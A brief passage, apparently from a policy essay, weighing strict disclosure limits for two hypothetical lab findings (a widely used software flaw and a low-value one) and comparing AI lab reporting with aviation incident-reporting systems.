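The case for strict limits is clearest for Finding B, which has little offensive value and which a lab can easily keep to itself. It is least certain for Finding A, because a flaw in widely used software could be very valuable to an intelligence agency. The large number of aviation reports suggests that people will report mistakes when they trust the rules, but pilots who report also gain protection from penalties, and nobody knows how many would have reported without it. No comparable figures exist for AI labs.
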